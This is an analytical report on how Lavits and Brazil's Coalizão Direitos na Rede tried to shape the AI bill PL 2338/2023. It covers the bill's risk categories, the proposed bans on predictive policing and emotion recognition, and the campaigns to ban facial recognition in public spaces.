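# Lavits and civil society positions on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

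## Lavits, the Coalition and the bill

Brazil's Congress has been working towards a general law on artificial intelligence since 2020. PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill) has advanced furthest. It sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some, and allows others only if the companies and agencies behind them accept extra duties. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025.

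Lavits, the Latin American Network of Surveillance, Technology and Society Studies, was one of dozens of civil society groups that tried to shape the bill. It took part mostly as one of about fifty members of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede ("the Coalition"), a Brazilian alliance for digital rights. Most of the documents relevant to Lavits's position therefore carry the Coalition's name, and it takes some care to work out how much of their content can be attributed to Lavits.

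### Lavits

Lavits dates from 2009. Firmino and Bruno, who write as insiders in *Building a Latin American Agenda for Studies on Surveillance, Technology, and Society*, describe a network that Brazilians have largely run, with important contributions from Argentina, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Its researchers come from fields as varied as law, psychology, computer science and urban studies, and activists and artists also take part. Money has been tight, but the Ford Foundation has supported the network since 2015 and paid for two larger projects. Lavits had held six international symposiums by about 2022.

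The network's research is more concrete than its vocabulary (decolonial agendas, technopolitics). One team looked at 335 public universities and other higher education institutions in South America and found that around 80% had agreements with big technology firms, chiefly Google and Microsoft. Another project, with local partners in Rio de Janeiro, documented how police shot from helicopters over the favelas. Firmino and Bruno, themselves part of the network, credit the project's report and other groups' actions with influencing the Supreme Court's decision to prohibit police operations in the favelas during the pandemic.

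Lavits's clearest policy aim on AI is a ban on facial recognition. It has worked with activists and legislators on bills to ban the technology. When Firmino and Bruno wrote, such bills were under way in the cities of Curitiba, Recife and Rio de Janeiro and in the states of Paraná and Rio de Janeiro. Firmino and Bruno called a federal ban, which would override state and city laws, the "ambitious goal", and a general AI law is an obvious place for one.

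A brief search turned up no text on PL 2338/2023 that Lavits issued in its own name, though one may well exist. Without it, the only evidence is signatures, membership lists and the work of individuals, which doesn't establish Lavits's collective position on the bill's risk categories or liability rules.

### The Coalition

A group of organisations launched the Coalizão Direitos na Rede in Porto Alegre on 13 July 2016, at that year's Brazilian internet forum. Its *Rights in Network Coalition’s Declaration* does not mention AI. The founders worried about data caps on broadband, the blocking of websites and police access to subscriber data without a warrant. They committed themselves to universal internet access, privacy, free expression and a strong role for CGI.br, the steering committee through which several sectors of society help govern the Brazilian internet.

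The Coalition listed 51 member organisations in 2022 and 53 in August 2025. In August 2026, the list under its online declaration had 44. Lavits is on all three lists. The 2026 list does not prove that Lavits was a founder, because the Coalition has clearly updated it. It includes groups that were not on the 2022 list, such as data_labe, a Rio de Janeiro organisation.

A working group on AI does the Coalition's specialist work. It has one or two "focal points", usually people from member organisations, who sign submissions with the Coalition's executive secretary. In 2022 the focal points were Cynthia Picolo, of the policy laboratory LAPIN, and André Fernandes, of the Recife research institute IP.rec. By 2025 they were Paula Guedes and Fernanda Rodrigues. The declaration promises coordinated action but sets no voting rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether any one of the fifty member organisations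 argued for a paragraph, accepted it reluctantly or never read it.

On copyright, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) asked the Senate's legal experts to keep and widen a clause that let developers train AI systems on protected works. It argued that mining a text extracts information from it and does not affect the author's market. The emphasis was different on the day of the Senate vote in December 2024, when Guedes, speaking for the working group in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), said that digital artists were losing work to AI and that copyright needed attention because AI uses human labour.

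The two statements may be compatible, since the first was mainly about research and innovation. Still, it would be rash to attribute either position to Lavits. Firmino and Bruno treat the extraction of data and knowledge by large corporations as a continuation of colonialism, a view that fits poorly with a broad right to mine data.

### The bill's path

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, in February 2020, and the Chamber approved it after what Coalizão Direitos na Rede called a hurried passage. The bill listed principles for AI but imposed few obligations. It directed the authorities to base liability, as a general rule, on fault, so someone harmed by an AI system would normally have to show that the developer or operator had done something wrong. The Coalition warned that the text might amount to a set of ethical parameters with no means of putting them into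 effect.

In the Senate, PL 21/2020 joined two other AI bills, and senators set up a commission of 18 legal experts (the jurists' commission) to draft a replacement for all three. The commission's work became the basis of the bill that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed in 2023. A temporary committee (the Senate AI committee) then rewrote the bill. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, the legislator who reports on a bill and proposes new versions of it.

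| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Bismarck introduces PL 21/2020 in the Chamber |
| February 2022 | The Senate creates the jurists' commission |
| December 2022 | The jurists' commission delivers its report |
| 3 May 2023 | Pacheco files PL 2338/2023 (the original text) |
| 16 August 2023 | The bill goes to the Senate AI committee |
| 24 April 2024 | Gomes presents a preliminary replacement (the April 2024 draft) |
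| 5 December 2024 | The Senate AI committee approves its version |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves the bill (the Senate text) |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends the bill to the Chamber |

The dates from May 2023 onwards come from the official record of the bill's passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), except for the date of Gomes's draft. A joint submission of 9 May 2024 by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other bodies dates the draft to the committee meeting of 24 April. The official record for that day lists the meeting and two incoming documents, but no draft. Gomes's formal report followed on 7 June. Four senators had their votes against the bill recorded on 10 December.

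The same record lists the guests at the committee's public hearings, ten in October and November 2023 and four between July and September 2024. None of the listed guests spoke for Lavits. Picolo, Rodrigues and Fernandes appeared in October 2023 for their own institutes, which are Coalition members, and Guedes spoke for the Coalition itself on 2 July 2024.

Access to the hearings was uneven. The hearing of 1 July 2024 dealt with how to classify AI systems by risk, and most of the bill depends on that classification. The seven guests came mainly from software and industry associations and start-ups, and none represented a digital rights organisation.

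### What Lavits signed

Lavits signed the Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Open Letter* of 23 February 2022, addressed to Pacheco, Gomes and the chair of the new jurists' commission. The signatories welcomed the commission but objected to its composition, pointing out that it had no black or indigenous jurists and took no account of Brazil's regions or the people AI systems affect.

AI can reproduce discrimination by race, gender and class, and they also thought a commission without anyone from the groups most exposed to it would have trouble seeing the risks it was supposed to regulate. They doubted that lawyers alone could settle questions such as algorithmic opacity, and wanted computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists involved. They asked Pacheco to appoint more members and the commission to hold hearings with gender and racial parity among the speakers.

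The complaint had some effect. Ação Educativa, itself a Coalition member, judged in *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) that a broader range of speakers at the commission's hearings had partly solved the problem. Critics still noted that the jurists had disregarded recommendations from civil society, including a ban on facial recognition. The same problem recurred in the Senate AI committee, where groups also complained that they could not follow the internal proceedings.

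Lavits is on record as a signatory of the letter, but this is thin evidence about Lavits in particular. The list of signatories includes all 51 members that the Coalition reported four months later, along with four outside organisations and the Coalition itself. Either all 51 members agreed separately or somebody attached the membership list.

Later documents give even less evidence of Lavits's involvement. Picolo, Fernandes and the executive secretary signed the Coalition's submission of 30 June 2022 to the jurists' commission, and Lavits appears only in the attached list of members, as number 41 of 51. On 7 August 2025, the Coalition wrote to the Chamber's special committee on AI, offering two short briefings on the bill and asking for meetings with deputies. The letter accompanied Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). The executive secretary signed it,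 and Lavits is number 43 of the 53 members listed underneath. These lists show that Lavits still belonged to the Coalition, but not that it helped write the documents. Nor does membership show that Lavits helped write the Coalition's main analysis of the bill's original text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023).

On 14 April 2023 the Coalition published another open letter, at a moment when the jurists' report had been sitting in the Senate for four months. Coalizão Direitos na Rede now defended the commission whose make-up it had criticised. The signatories called the original PL 21/2020 a mere letter of principles and asked senators to introduce the jurists' text in its place, imperfect as it was, so that Congress could debate it. Pacheco filed the bill 19 days later. (Nothing in the letter or the Senate's record shows that one led to the other.)

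Like most members of the Coalition, Lavits did not sign the April letter separately. The Coalition signed as a whole, and only 12 of the 51 members on the 2022 list also signed individually.

Paulo Faltay, one of the 39 people who signed as individuals, has collaborated with Lavits on one project. He and Paula Cardoso wrote a 2021 case study of the automated handling of unemployment in Brazil's national employment service, which Derechos Digitales (2022) lists as a partnership with Lavits and MediaLab.UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. This does not establish that he is a member of Lavits.

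The largest open letter came out on 8 July 2024, the day before the Senate AI committee was due to consider the bill, though senators then postponed the item. In *Inteligência artificial e garantia de direitos*, Resende (2025) examined which parts of society had mobilised behind the letter. She copied the list of signatories on 25 August 2024, looked up each organisation's website and social media profiles, and sorted the organisations by type, main subject and geographical reach.

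Resende counted 61 organisations and 81 individuals. NGOs, networks, research groups and laboratories made up more than half of the organisations, and nearly half of all the organisations worked locally. The best represented subjects were arts and culture, digital rights and technology, communication, and education. The presence of the arts fits events in the Senate that month, where the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat had testified on 3 July. The total of 142 signatories is small for a country of more than 200 million people, and signing takes little effort, so Resende's reading of it as a sign of growing participation is generous. She does not name the organisations, so her study does not show whether Lavits signed.

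### Members at work elsewhere

People from Lavits also took part in the Senate process through other organisations. The best documented case is Jamila Venturini. *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* (Garcìa Veiga, 2021) identifies her as a member of Lavits. She was then regional coordinator of Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation based in Santiago, Chile. She was its executive director by 10 June 2022, when she emailed its submission to the jurists' commission.

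The submission is sharper on some points than the Coalition's letters. Derechos Digitales argued that ethical principles alone could not balance rights against economic development, and that a vague law might do harm by lending legitimacy to technologies whose lawfulness Brazilians were still disputing, especially facial recognition. It said the jurists could either keep the law general and explicitly exclude certain kinds of system, or write specific limits for each application. To regulate AI in policing, it argued, they would first need more members, more time and a new round of consultation.

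This is a Derechos Digitales text, not a joint one with Lavits, although Venturini is a member of Lavits. It shows that a Lavits member was making a detailed case to the drafters at a stage when the network itself appears only in a list.

### The Rio meeting of August 2024

In August 2024, Lavits co-organised a meeting under its own name with Derechos Digitales, MediaLab.UFRJ, the Tierra Común network and the Feminist AI Research Network. Latin American academics and activists met at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro from 21 to 23 August, and officials from UNESCO and the Inter-American human rights system took part. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024) summarises the discussions, which were held in seven round tables of about an hour each and in working groups on data, design, methodology, research and public policy.

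The Senate AI committee was between hearings on PL 2338/2023 at the time, yet the bill does not come up in the chapter on governance and regulation. Brazil appears there for other reasons. Participants wanted to make use of its presidency of the G20, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of government commitments, had placed it with Uruguay and Chile at the top of the Latin American ranking. (Some in the room doubted that an index could capture such things at all.)

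The most specific remarks on Brazil came from Pablo Nunes, a sociologist who runs O Panóptico, a project that monitors police technology. He said that facial recognition had spread during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency and that city governments were buying it although the constitution gives them no powers over public security.

Mendes names Fernanda Bruno as a founder of Lavits and reports her saying that algorithmic systems "hijack the future", because their forecasts help to bring about what they forecast and the constant talk of what AI will do next distracts people from the present. Bruno also signed the foreword with Venturini and Paola Ricaurte of Tierra Común. It is the closest thing in this record to a statement on AI regulation by someone who can speak for the network's outlook. The three want regulators to have a much wider remit than sorting applications by risk. They want them to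 look beyond the effects of finished systems to what goes into making them, such as minerals from indigenous land, water for data centres and badly paid workers who label data.

The participants complained that heavy lobbying by technology companies was producing hasty debates without trade unions, academics or the communities that would bear the consequences. Some also worried about overregulation. They favoured a law that regulates systems according to their function and the level of risk in their use, and that takes a precautionary approach, especially to systems that predict how people will behave.

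## Which AI uses to ban and which to call high risk

PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Facial recognition software can confirm a customer's identity or search a crowd for a suspect, and the bill treats these two uses very differently. Its bans apply to the excessive-risk class and its extra duties to the high-risk class. Other systems are subject only to general rules, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

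Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's summary of the original text, lists the main duties for high-risk systems, including an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm), tests of robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Gomes's report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, later let operators skip human oversight if they could show that it was impossible or took disproportionate effort, as long as they used other effective measures.

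The jurists' commission wanted every supplier to initially assess and classify the risk of its own system before putting it on the market. The regulator could then reclassify the system. By December 2024 this obligation had become a voluntary good practice, which Gomes justified by the need to encourage economic freedom.

The Coalition argued its position on the risk classes in two documents. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), who worked at LAPIN, wrote the August 2023 technical note for the Coalition, with suggested wording beside the original text. On 9 May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other bodies sent Gomes a joint submission on his April 2024 draft. The submission covers only autonomous weapons, police use of facial recognition and the high-risk list. The other signatories were a campaign against facial recognition, two criminal justice organisations, the group Complexos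 and researchers at the federal public defenders' school. Lavits did not sign either document in its own name.

### A list or a set of criteria

Article 17 of the original text listed 14 high-risk uses, so a company could check whether its own use was covered. The list included traffic control, school admissions, hiring, welfare eligibility, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, self-driving vehicles, health care and border control.

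The April 2024 draft replaced the list with 13 criteria and told the SIA, a planned system of regulators under one coordinating authority, to work out the details after public consultation. Regulators would ask how many people a system affected, whether they belonged to a vulnerable group, whether the harm was reversible and how hard the system was to explain or audit. These are sensible questions, but nobody could be sure which uses carried the extra duties until the regulators had answered them.

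The signatories of the joint submission wanted ten of the 14 uses back in the law. They left out the other four, which covered biometric identification and the prediction or analysis of crime, because they wanted to ban those. They would have kept nearly all the criteria for regulators to apply when adding new uses, but they struck out "biometric identification systems" because it is a type of use, not a criterion. Their wording would also have let sector regulators make exceptions to the list.

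That concession left the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both accepted that regulators would adjust the high-risk class over time, but they disagreed about what should happen before then. A list in the law would subject hiring software to the extra duties until a regulator exempted it, whereas criteria alone would impose no extra duties until a regulator acted, which companies would have a strong incentive to delay.

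The submission gives more political reasons. The signatories saw the change as an attempt to suspend duties that companies found burdensome, leaving the public less protected. The list in the European Union's AI Act had inspired article 17, and they objected that Europeans would end up with firmer guarantees than people on the periphery, even though the bill claims to put the human person at its centre. They also argued that education and the management of workers could not wait for future agreements.

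The argument for flexibility begins with how quickly the technology changes. IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, argued that rules tied to technical standards soon go out of date and that the law should regulate how people use AI. The federal audit court had warned that excessive or premature regulation could hold back innovation, and wanted rules that regulators could revise quickly. Gomes cited the court in his June 2024 report, which Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) reproduces.

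ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, asked for agile ways to monitor and reduce risks, including risks from technologies that don't exist yet. It also complained that the bill ignored competition and jobs, and wanted protection for new companies entering the market.

Industry's position is easier to establish than its reasoning. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wants clear rules that promote innovation. Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the national industry confederation (CNI) resisted the bill. It blamed the failure of an earlier committee vote on lobbying by CNI and technology companies, and on opposition from the right.

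In July 2024, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed two amendments that would have made the law more flexible. According to Senado Federal, amendment 135 would have deleted the preliminary assessment, and amendment 136 would have left each sector's regulator to define high risk after a regulatory impact study.

Some of these arguments support a list at least as well as they support criteria. Article 17 already does what IAB recommends, because it lists activities, such as hiring, that stay the same when the technology changes. A list also makes it easier to write clear rules than 13 criteria that regulators have yet to apply. The better objection is that a list is crude, since "applications in the area of health" covers appointment reminders as well as diagnostic tools, and someone has to pay for an impact assessment of each. The exceptions in the joint submission would solve much of this problem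 if regulators granted them.

The list returned within a month. ITS Rio's *100 IA* tests more than a hundred AI projects against the bill's risk classes, using the high-risk list in Gomes's report of 7 June 2024. The changes in his 4 July report, including any to the list, did not affect the analysis.

Gomes later defended an open list, to which regulators could add. He argued that if the list were closed, companies in unlisted sectors could run equally risky systems without the duties, and this unfair advantage could hurt Brazilian industry. He also tightened the regulators' obligation to give reasons for each addition. Brasil de Fato reported that in the final negotiations Gomes removed risk to the integrity of information as one of the criteria for additions, at the opposition's request.

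### A hospital that ranks its patients

Software that a hospital uses to rank patients waiting for treatment would be high risk under the original text, because article 17 covers health applications without any condition. Under the April 2024 draft, regulators would consider health applications only where there was a risk to people's physical integrity. The hospital could argue that its software poses no such risk because it manages a queue and doesn't treat patients.

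Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the other signatories rejected that distinction because how a health service is managed affects the care it gives. For example, a patient whom the software ranks last is treated last. Their version restored the unconditional wording, so the ranking system would again be high risk from the start. The Coalition did not raise health again when it commented on the Senate's list in August 2025, which suggests that the Senate had met at least part of the demand.

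The signatories' example is a formula for estimating kidney function that produced different results for black patients and left them at the end of transplant lists for years. The harm was serious, but the example fits their argument badly. A transplant queue clearly puts physical integrity at risk, so the condition in the April 2024 draft would have covered it. Software that schedules routine appointments would have been a better example.

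It is also doubtful that the formula counts as AI. The version of 3 December 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy, infers from the data it receives how to generate results such as predictions or recommendations. A kidney formula applies coefficients that researchers fixed in advance to a blood test result and a few facts about the patient, so the computer does not infer how to produce the estimate. The formula could qualify if deriving the coefficients from patient data counted as inference, or if making any estimate did, but many spreadsheets would then be AI too.

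A hospital that ranked patients by the formula alone would probably stay outside the law, even with health on the high-risk list. But if it feeds the formula's estimate into software that has learned from past cases how to rank patients, the combined system is AI, and a competent impact assessment would have to examine the formula as one of its inputs.

### Predictive policing

The original text classed two kinds of police software as high risk. One estimates whether a person will commit a crime or reoffend, and the other searches large collections of data for patterns in crime. Azevedo and colleagues wanted to ban both. Their argument runs roughly like this:

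1. The crime data that feed these systems are opaque, inconsistent and marked by racism.
2. Software that learns from the data directs police attention back to the same people, and the results become new data.
3. Nobody has shown a gain in public safety to set against this.
4. The harm is difficult to prevent, reduce or compensate, which is how the authors define an unacceptable risk.
5. A high-risk use is a permitted use, so putting predictive policing in that class gives it legal approval.
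6. Congress should therefore ban it.

The argument that listing a use as high risk gives it legal approval is weaker than it seems, because everything on the list is lawful, including hiring software, which the authors do not want to ban. The effect of listing also depends on what the police may already do. If predictive software is lawful today, listing it adds duties and is an improvement. If its legality is in doubt, listing it gives police forces an argument they now lack. Derechos Digitales raised this worry with the jurists in 2022.

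The case for a ban depends mostly on the claim that safeguards will not work, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Azevedo and colleagues cite ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, as proof of bias against black people. But COMPAS does not direct police patrols, and a supporter of the high-risk class could say that compulsory testing exists to catch this kind of error. Azevedo and colleagues also report far more police stops in other countries, along with evictions, job losses and expulsions from school. These harms are harder to test for in a laboratory.

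They also argue that the constitution allows the state to punish people for their actions, not for who they are. Scoring someone's personality breaks that principle even if the score is accurate, so better testing can't fix it. This is a stronger argument for a ban than the one about errors, although it applies best to scores that influence arrests or sentences and hardly at all to a search for patterns in burglaries.

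The April 2024 draft banned systems that assess personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate the risk that a person or group will commit a crime. The Senate text keeps this ban in article 13, but only for systems with that purpose. Article 14 lists the profiling of individuals by administrative authorities to predict offences as high risk, which means it is permitted. It is hard to see how both provisions can apply to the same software, and an agency buying such software would naturally cite article 14. A program that forecasts where crimes will happen without profiling anybody seems to fall outside the ban.

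### Weapons, emotions and social scores

The bill defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Azevedo and colleagues wanted to ban lethal ones because hardly any human judgement enters the decision and no one can hold the operators fully responsible. The April 2024 draft instead prohibited only weapons that lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violated international humanitarian law. It required operators of other autonomous weapons to limit where and when the weapons worked, monitor them and be able to stop them.

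The signatories of the joint submission objected to putting any such conditions in a general AI law. They said that no other country's AI law did so and that Brazilian society had not yet debated the issue. They also feared that the conditions would open the way to police use inside Brazil. They wanted a separate law on autonomous weapons, and their edits seem to reduce the item in this bill to a plain prohibition. They added that article 13 of the draft, which set rules for weapons, contradicted article 1, which excluded national defence from the law.

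The Senate text bans autonomous weapons without conditions, but the version of 3 December still exempted systems that serve only national defence. That exemption means the ban applies mainly to the police and leaves the armed forces to a future law, which is close to what the signatories had asked for.

Azevedo and colleagues argued that there is no scientific basis for reading emotions from facial expressions alone. They wanted to ban emotion recognition and delete a clause that required operators to tell people about its use, since a duty to notify implies permission. The joint submission contains no such ban, but its signatories cited facial recognition in schools, including emotion monitoring in Paraná, when they asked for stronger protection of children's freedom and development.

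The Senate classed emotion recognition as high risk but defined it oddly. Article 14 refers to "biometric identification and authentication systems" for recognising emotions, and the 3 December version defines both terms as aiming to establish or confirm who somebody is. A camera system that detects whether a shopper looks annoyed, without identifying her, may therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

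Social scoring caused the least dispute. The original text banned public authorities from using a universal score to rank people by their social behaviour or personality for access to goods, services and public policies. The ban applies only when the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so the state can argue that a particular score is neither. It does not cover private companies. Azevedo and colleagues described the danger more broadly, as any rating of trustworthiness that unfairly limits people's rights, but they proposed no change to the wording, and the Senate kept it. The lack of a ban on private scoring matters more now that the Senate has removed credit scoring from the high-risk list.

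### What the Senate accepted

The table compares the demands of 2023 and 2024 with articles 13 and 14 of the Senate text, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede reprinted them for deputies in August 2025. "Obtained" means that the text matches the demand, not that the demand caused the match.

| Senate text | Asked | Obtained | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 13, opening | Ban the development and distribution of excessive-risk systems as well as their use | Ban on development | Ban on distribution |
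| Art. 13, I(c) | Ban tools that score people's risk of offending | Ban where this is the system's purpose | Profiling by administrative authorities stays high risk (art. 14, X) |
| Art. 13, II | Ban social scoring | Ban for public authorities, as in the original text | Nothing |
| Art. 13, III | Remove the conditions for using autonomous weapons | Ban without conditions | Nothing |
| Art. 13, IV | Ban remote biometric identification in public security | Ban in principle | Four exceptions remain |
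| Art. 14 | Put the high-risk uses in the law and let regulators add more | A list open to additions | Credit scoring is missing, and the item on courts excludes administrative tasks |
| Art. 14, IX | Ban the analysis of crime data about individuals | High-risk status | Ban |
| Art. 14, XI | Ban emotion recognition | High-risk status | Ban |

The Coalition did well on the structure of the law, since Congress, rather than regulators, would write the first list. It did worse on police technology, where each ban it won has a purpose test, a set of exceptions or a competing item on the high-risk list.

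### The Coalition's proposals to the Chamber

In an August 2025 paper on these gaps, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked deputies to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again, with a simplified version or a waiver possible for small companies and start-ups. It argued that this would not affect innovation at all, because the bill does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. That claim is too strong, since a company would still have to pay for the assessment at launch, but the cost of a short self-assessment is modest. If the assessment is not compulsory, a company can sell a high-risk system without checking whether it is high-risk.

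Small companies would get no relief from the high-risk duties themselves, because the Coalition feared that large groups would otherwise leave risky products to start-ups and buy the start-ups later.

The Coalition also objected to the phrase "with the purpose of" in article 13. Intent is hard to prove, and the phrase exempts a tool that can generate child sexual abuse material if its developers did not build it for that. But the replacement wording is also flawed, because it limits the ban on harmful manipulation to "subliminal techniques", a restriction the Senate text had dropped. The ban would no longer cover open manipulation.

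The Coalition wanted credit scoring and content recommendation systems returned to the high-risk list. It argued that studies show a high risk of discrimination in credit scoring, and that people who lose access to credit also lose access to other rights. It also wanted to move the profiling of individuals to predict offences into the prohibited class, and to classify AI used in the courts' administrative work as high risk, since even routine tasks can affect access to justice.

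The Coalition had softened two of its positions since 2023. It still asked for a ban on emotion recognition in public and semi-open spaces, but now accepted it in clinical settings for therapy, with informed consent and direct human supervision. This exception is hard to reconcile with its main argument that faces do not reveal emotions, because a patient's consent does not make the readings more accurate. The proposed ban also keeps the Senate's reference to identification and authentication, so it may leave out the same cameras.

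The larger retreat was over police searches of crime data for behavioural patterns. Azevedo and colleagues had wanted to ban these searches, but by 2025 the Coalition would accept classifying them as high risk if the police respected data protection principles and anonymised the data "when possible".

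## Facial recognition in public spaces

In June 2022, while the jurists' commission was still working, Lavits helped organise #SaiDaMinhaCara (roughly "get out of my face"), a campaign to ban facial recognition in public spaces. Its partners were MediaLab.UFRJ, the digital rights group Coding Rights, the consumer institute Idec and the policing research centre CESeC.

The organisers drafted a model bill and offered it to legislators around the country. According to Coding Rights' *Legislators from all regions of Brazil present bills to ban facial recognition*, more than 50 legislators from 12 states and the Federal District had joined by 21 June. Most were state deputies and city councillors. The first two bills, both in Rio de Janeiro, dated from December 2021. Coding Rights saw a cross-party consensus, but the parties named in its announcement and in press reports (PSOL, PT and PCdoB) are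 all on the left.

Lavits's share of this work is less clear. Coding Rights names "MediaLab-UFRJ/Rede Lavits" as a single partner, but Brasil de Fato lists the two separately. In an interview about how the partners wrote the model bill, Pablo Nunes of CESeC mentioned MediaLab but not Lavits. Lavits probably took part through MediaLab. Débora Pio, a researcher at both, spoke for the campaign and argued that mass surveillance increases the vulnerability of people who already lack health care, schooling and work.

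A very broad ban proposed in São Paulo would have forbidden public bodies to buy, own, develop or use facial recognition, or to hire others to run it. *Projeto de Lei nº 385, de 2022* (Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de São Paulo, 2022) defines the technology to include verifying a person's identity, so the ban seems to cover a state website that checks a selfie against an identity photo. Nunes said the campaign was about public spaces, an aim that a narrower definition would have suited better.

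Lavits also signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), an open letter for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. The letter is dated 8 March 2022, and the Coalition's executive secretary emailed it to the jurists' commission on 20 June, the night before the #SaiDaMinhaCara announcement. Lavits is one of 46 signatory organisations, listed separately from the Coalition and MediaLab.UFRJ. Many Coalition members are missing and several outsiders appear, including associations of street vendors and sex workers from Pernambuco, so this time the list is not simply the Coalition's membership. Lavits's signature is therefore much better evidence of what the network wanted than its place on the February 2022 letter.

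The signatories wanted a ban at every level of government, including on systems run by contractors, and rejected a moratorium. They asked governments to stop existing projects, compensate people whose rights had been violated and publish the numbers of false matches and arrests. They also wanted companies to refuse to supply the technology for policing and development banks to refuse to fund it.

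The letter belongs to a second campaign, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights"). IHU (2023), a Jesuit university institute, reports that the campaign began at the Brazilian internet forum in June 2022, after a decision by the Coalition. It deals only with public security but covers the whole country, while #SaiDaMinhaCara worked mainly through state and city legislatures.

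Fernanda Bruno and Rodrigo Firmino presented the case for a ban on behalf of Lavits at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in 2023. Their presentation, *The technopolitics of face-recognition technology in Brazil* (Bruno and Firmino, 2023), listed six grounds, including disproportionality, the racist structure of the Brazilian state, cost and the lack of data showing that the technology helps the police. One of the last slides read, "Regulating AI = banning FR?" The presentation also covered the routine use of facial recognition in more than 1,600 schools in Paraná.

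### How live facial recognition works

Police who search a crowd use software that compares a captured face with a whole database to check whether the person is in it. Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024), a German political foundation active in Brazil, calls this identification.

With live cameras this happens continuously. The software finds each face in the video, converts it into a set of numbers that describe it, and compares those numbers with the ones stored for each person on a watchlist. It sends an alert when the similarity passes a threshold the operator has chosen. An officer looks at the alert and decides whether to stop the person.

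The system has to scan everyone, even if the police want only one person, because it cannot determine that a passer-by is not on the watchlist without first measuring her face.

Scanning so many people also makes false alerts common. Take a hypothetical station that 100,000 people pass through in a day, 20 of whom are on the watchlist. Suppose the system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others:

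- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are correct: 18 ÷ 118 ≈ 15%

About 85% of this system's alerts would be wrong, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise that it clears 99.9% of innocent people. If the false alert rate fell to one in 10,000, the system would produce about ten false alerts a day, and 64% of its alerts would be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the system then misses more of the people it is supposed to find.

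According to the 2022 letter, 98% of the faces that British police systems had matched to fugitives up to 2018 belonged to the wrong people. When almost nobody in a crowd is wanted, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, so the figure does not mean that the software misread 98% of the faces it scanned.

### The exceptions in three versions of the bill

All three versions of PL 2338/2023 allowed the police to use live identification in some circumstances, though the terms differed. None contained the total ban that Lavits had endorsed.

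| | Original text | April 2024 draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Police use allowed only on conditions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Specific federal law | Required before any use | Not required | Not required |
| Criminal investigation | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years; a judge authorises first | Exception; a judge authorises first | Exception; a judge authorises first, on reasonable evidence, if no other proof is available and the offence is not minor |
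| Victims and missing people | A judge authorises first | Exception | Exception, extended to serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety |
| Crimes in progress | Any crime; a judge authorises first | Exception | Exception for crimes punishable by more than two years; police inform a judge immediately |
| Fugitives and arrest warrants | No separate exception | Exception | Exception, extended to other restrictions ordered by a court |

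The important changes came between the original text and the April 2024 draft. The Senate text largely kept the draft's approach.

The Senate text's biggest change was to drop the requirement for a specific federal law. Brazil's data protection law largely leaves public security to separate legislation, which Congress had not passed, so the original text would have kept live facial recognition out of policing until Congress passed a law on it. Under the Senate text, police could use the exceptions as soon as the AI law took effect.

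Catching fugitives under the bill's exception means running facial recognition all day, because a person with an outstanding warrant may walk past any camera at any time. An investigation, by contrast, concerns particular suspects and eventually ends. The Senate text sets no minimum seriousness for the warrant, so the exception seems to cover people whom a court has ordered jailed for not paying child maintenance.

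The Senate text is stricter in other respects. It limits the exception for crimes in progress to more serious offences, and it requires investigators to show that other kinds of proof would not be enough. The original rule applied only to public security. The Senate's prohibition has no such limit, so as written it would also apply to private companies, such as a shopping centre that scans its customers. Police would still have more freedom than under the original text.

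### A judge's permission for crimes in progress

Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in its 2023 technical note that the original requirement for a judge's authorisation was unconstitutional for crimes in progress. The argument presumably rests on the constitutional rule that police may arrest someone caught in the act without a judge's order.

But the original text required authorisation to use the identification system, not to make the arrest. An officer who saw a robbery could still arrest the robber on the spot, but would need a judge's permission to search for the robber's face among everyone else's. The rule about arrests does not authorise that search.

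A stronger objection would have been the practical one that most robberies end before a judge can review a request. The police would therefore either not use the exception or ask for standing permission in advance, which would weaken the safeguard. Face matching also seems to add little here, because it can identify a person whose photograph is on file but does not detect a crime in progress.

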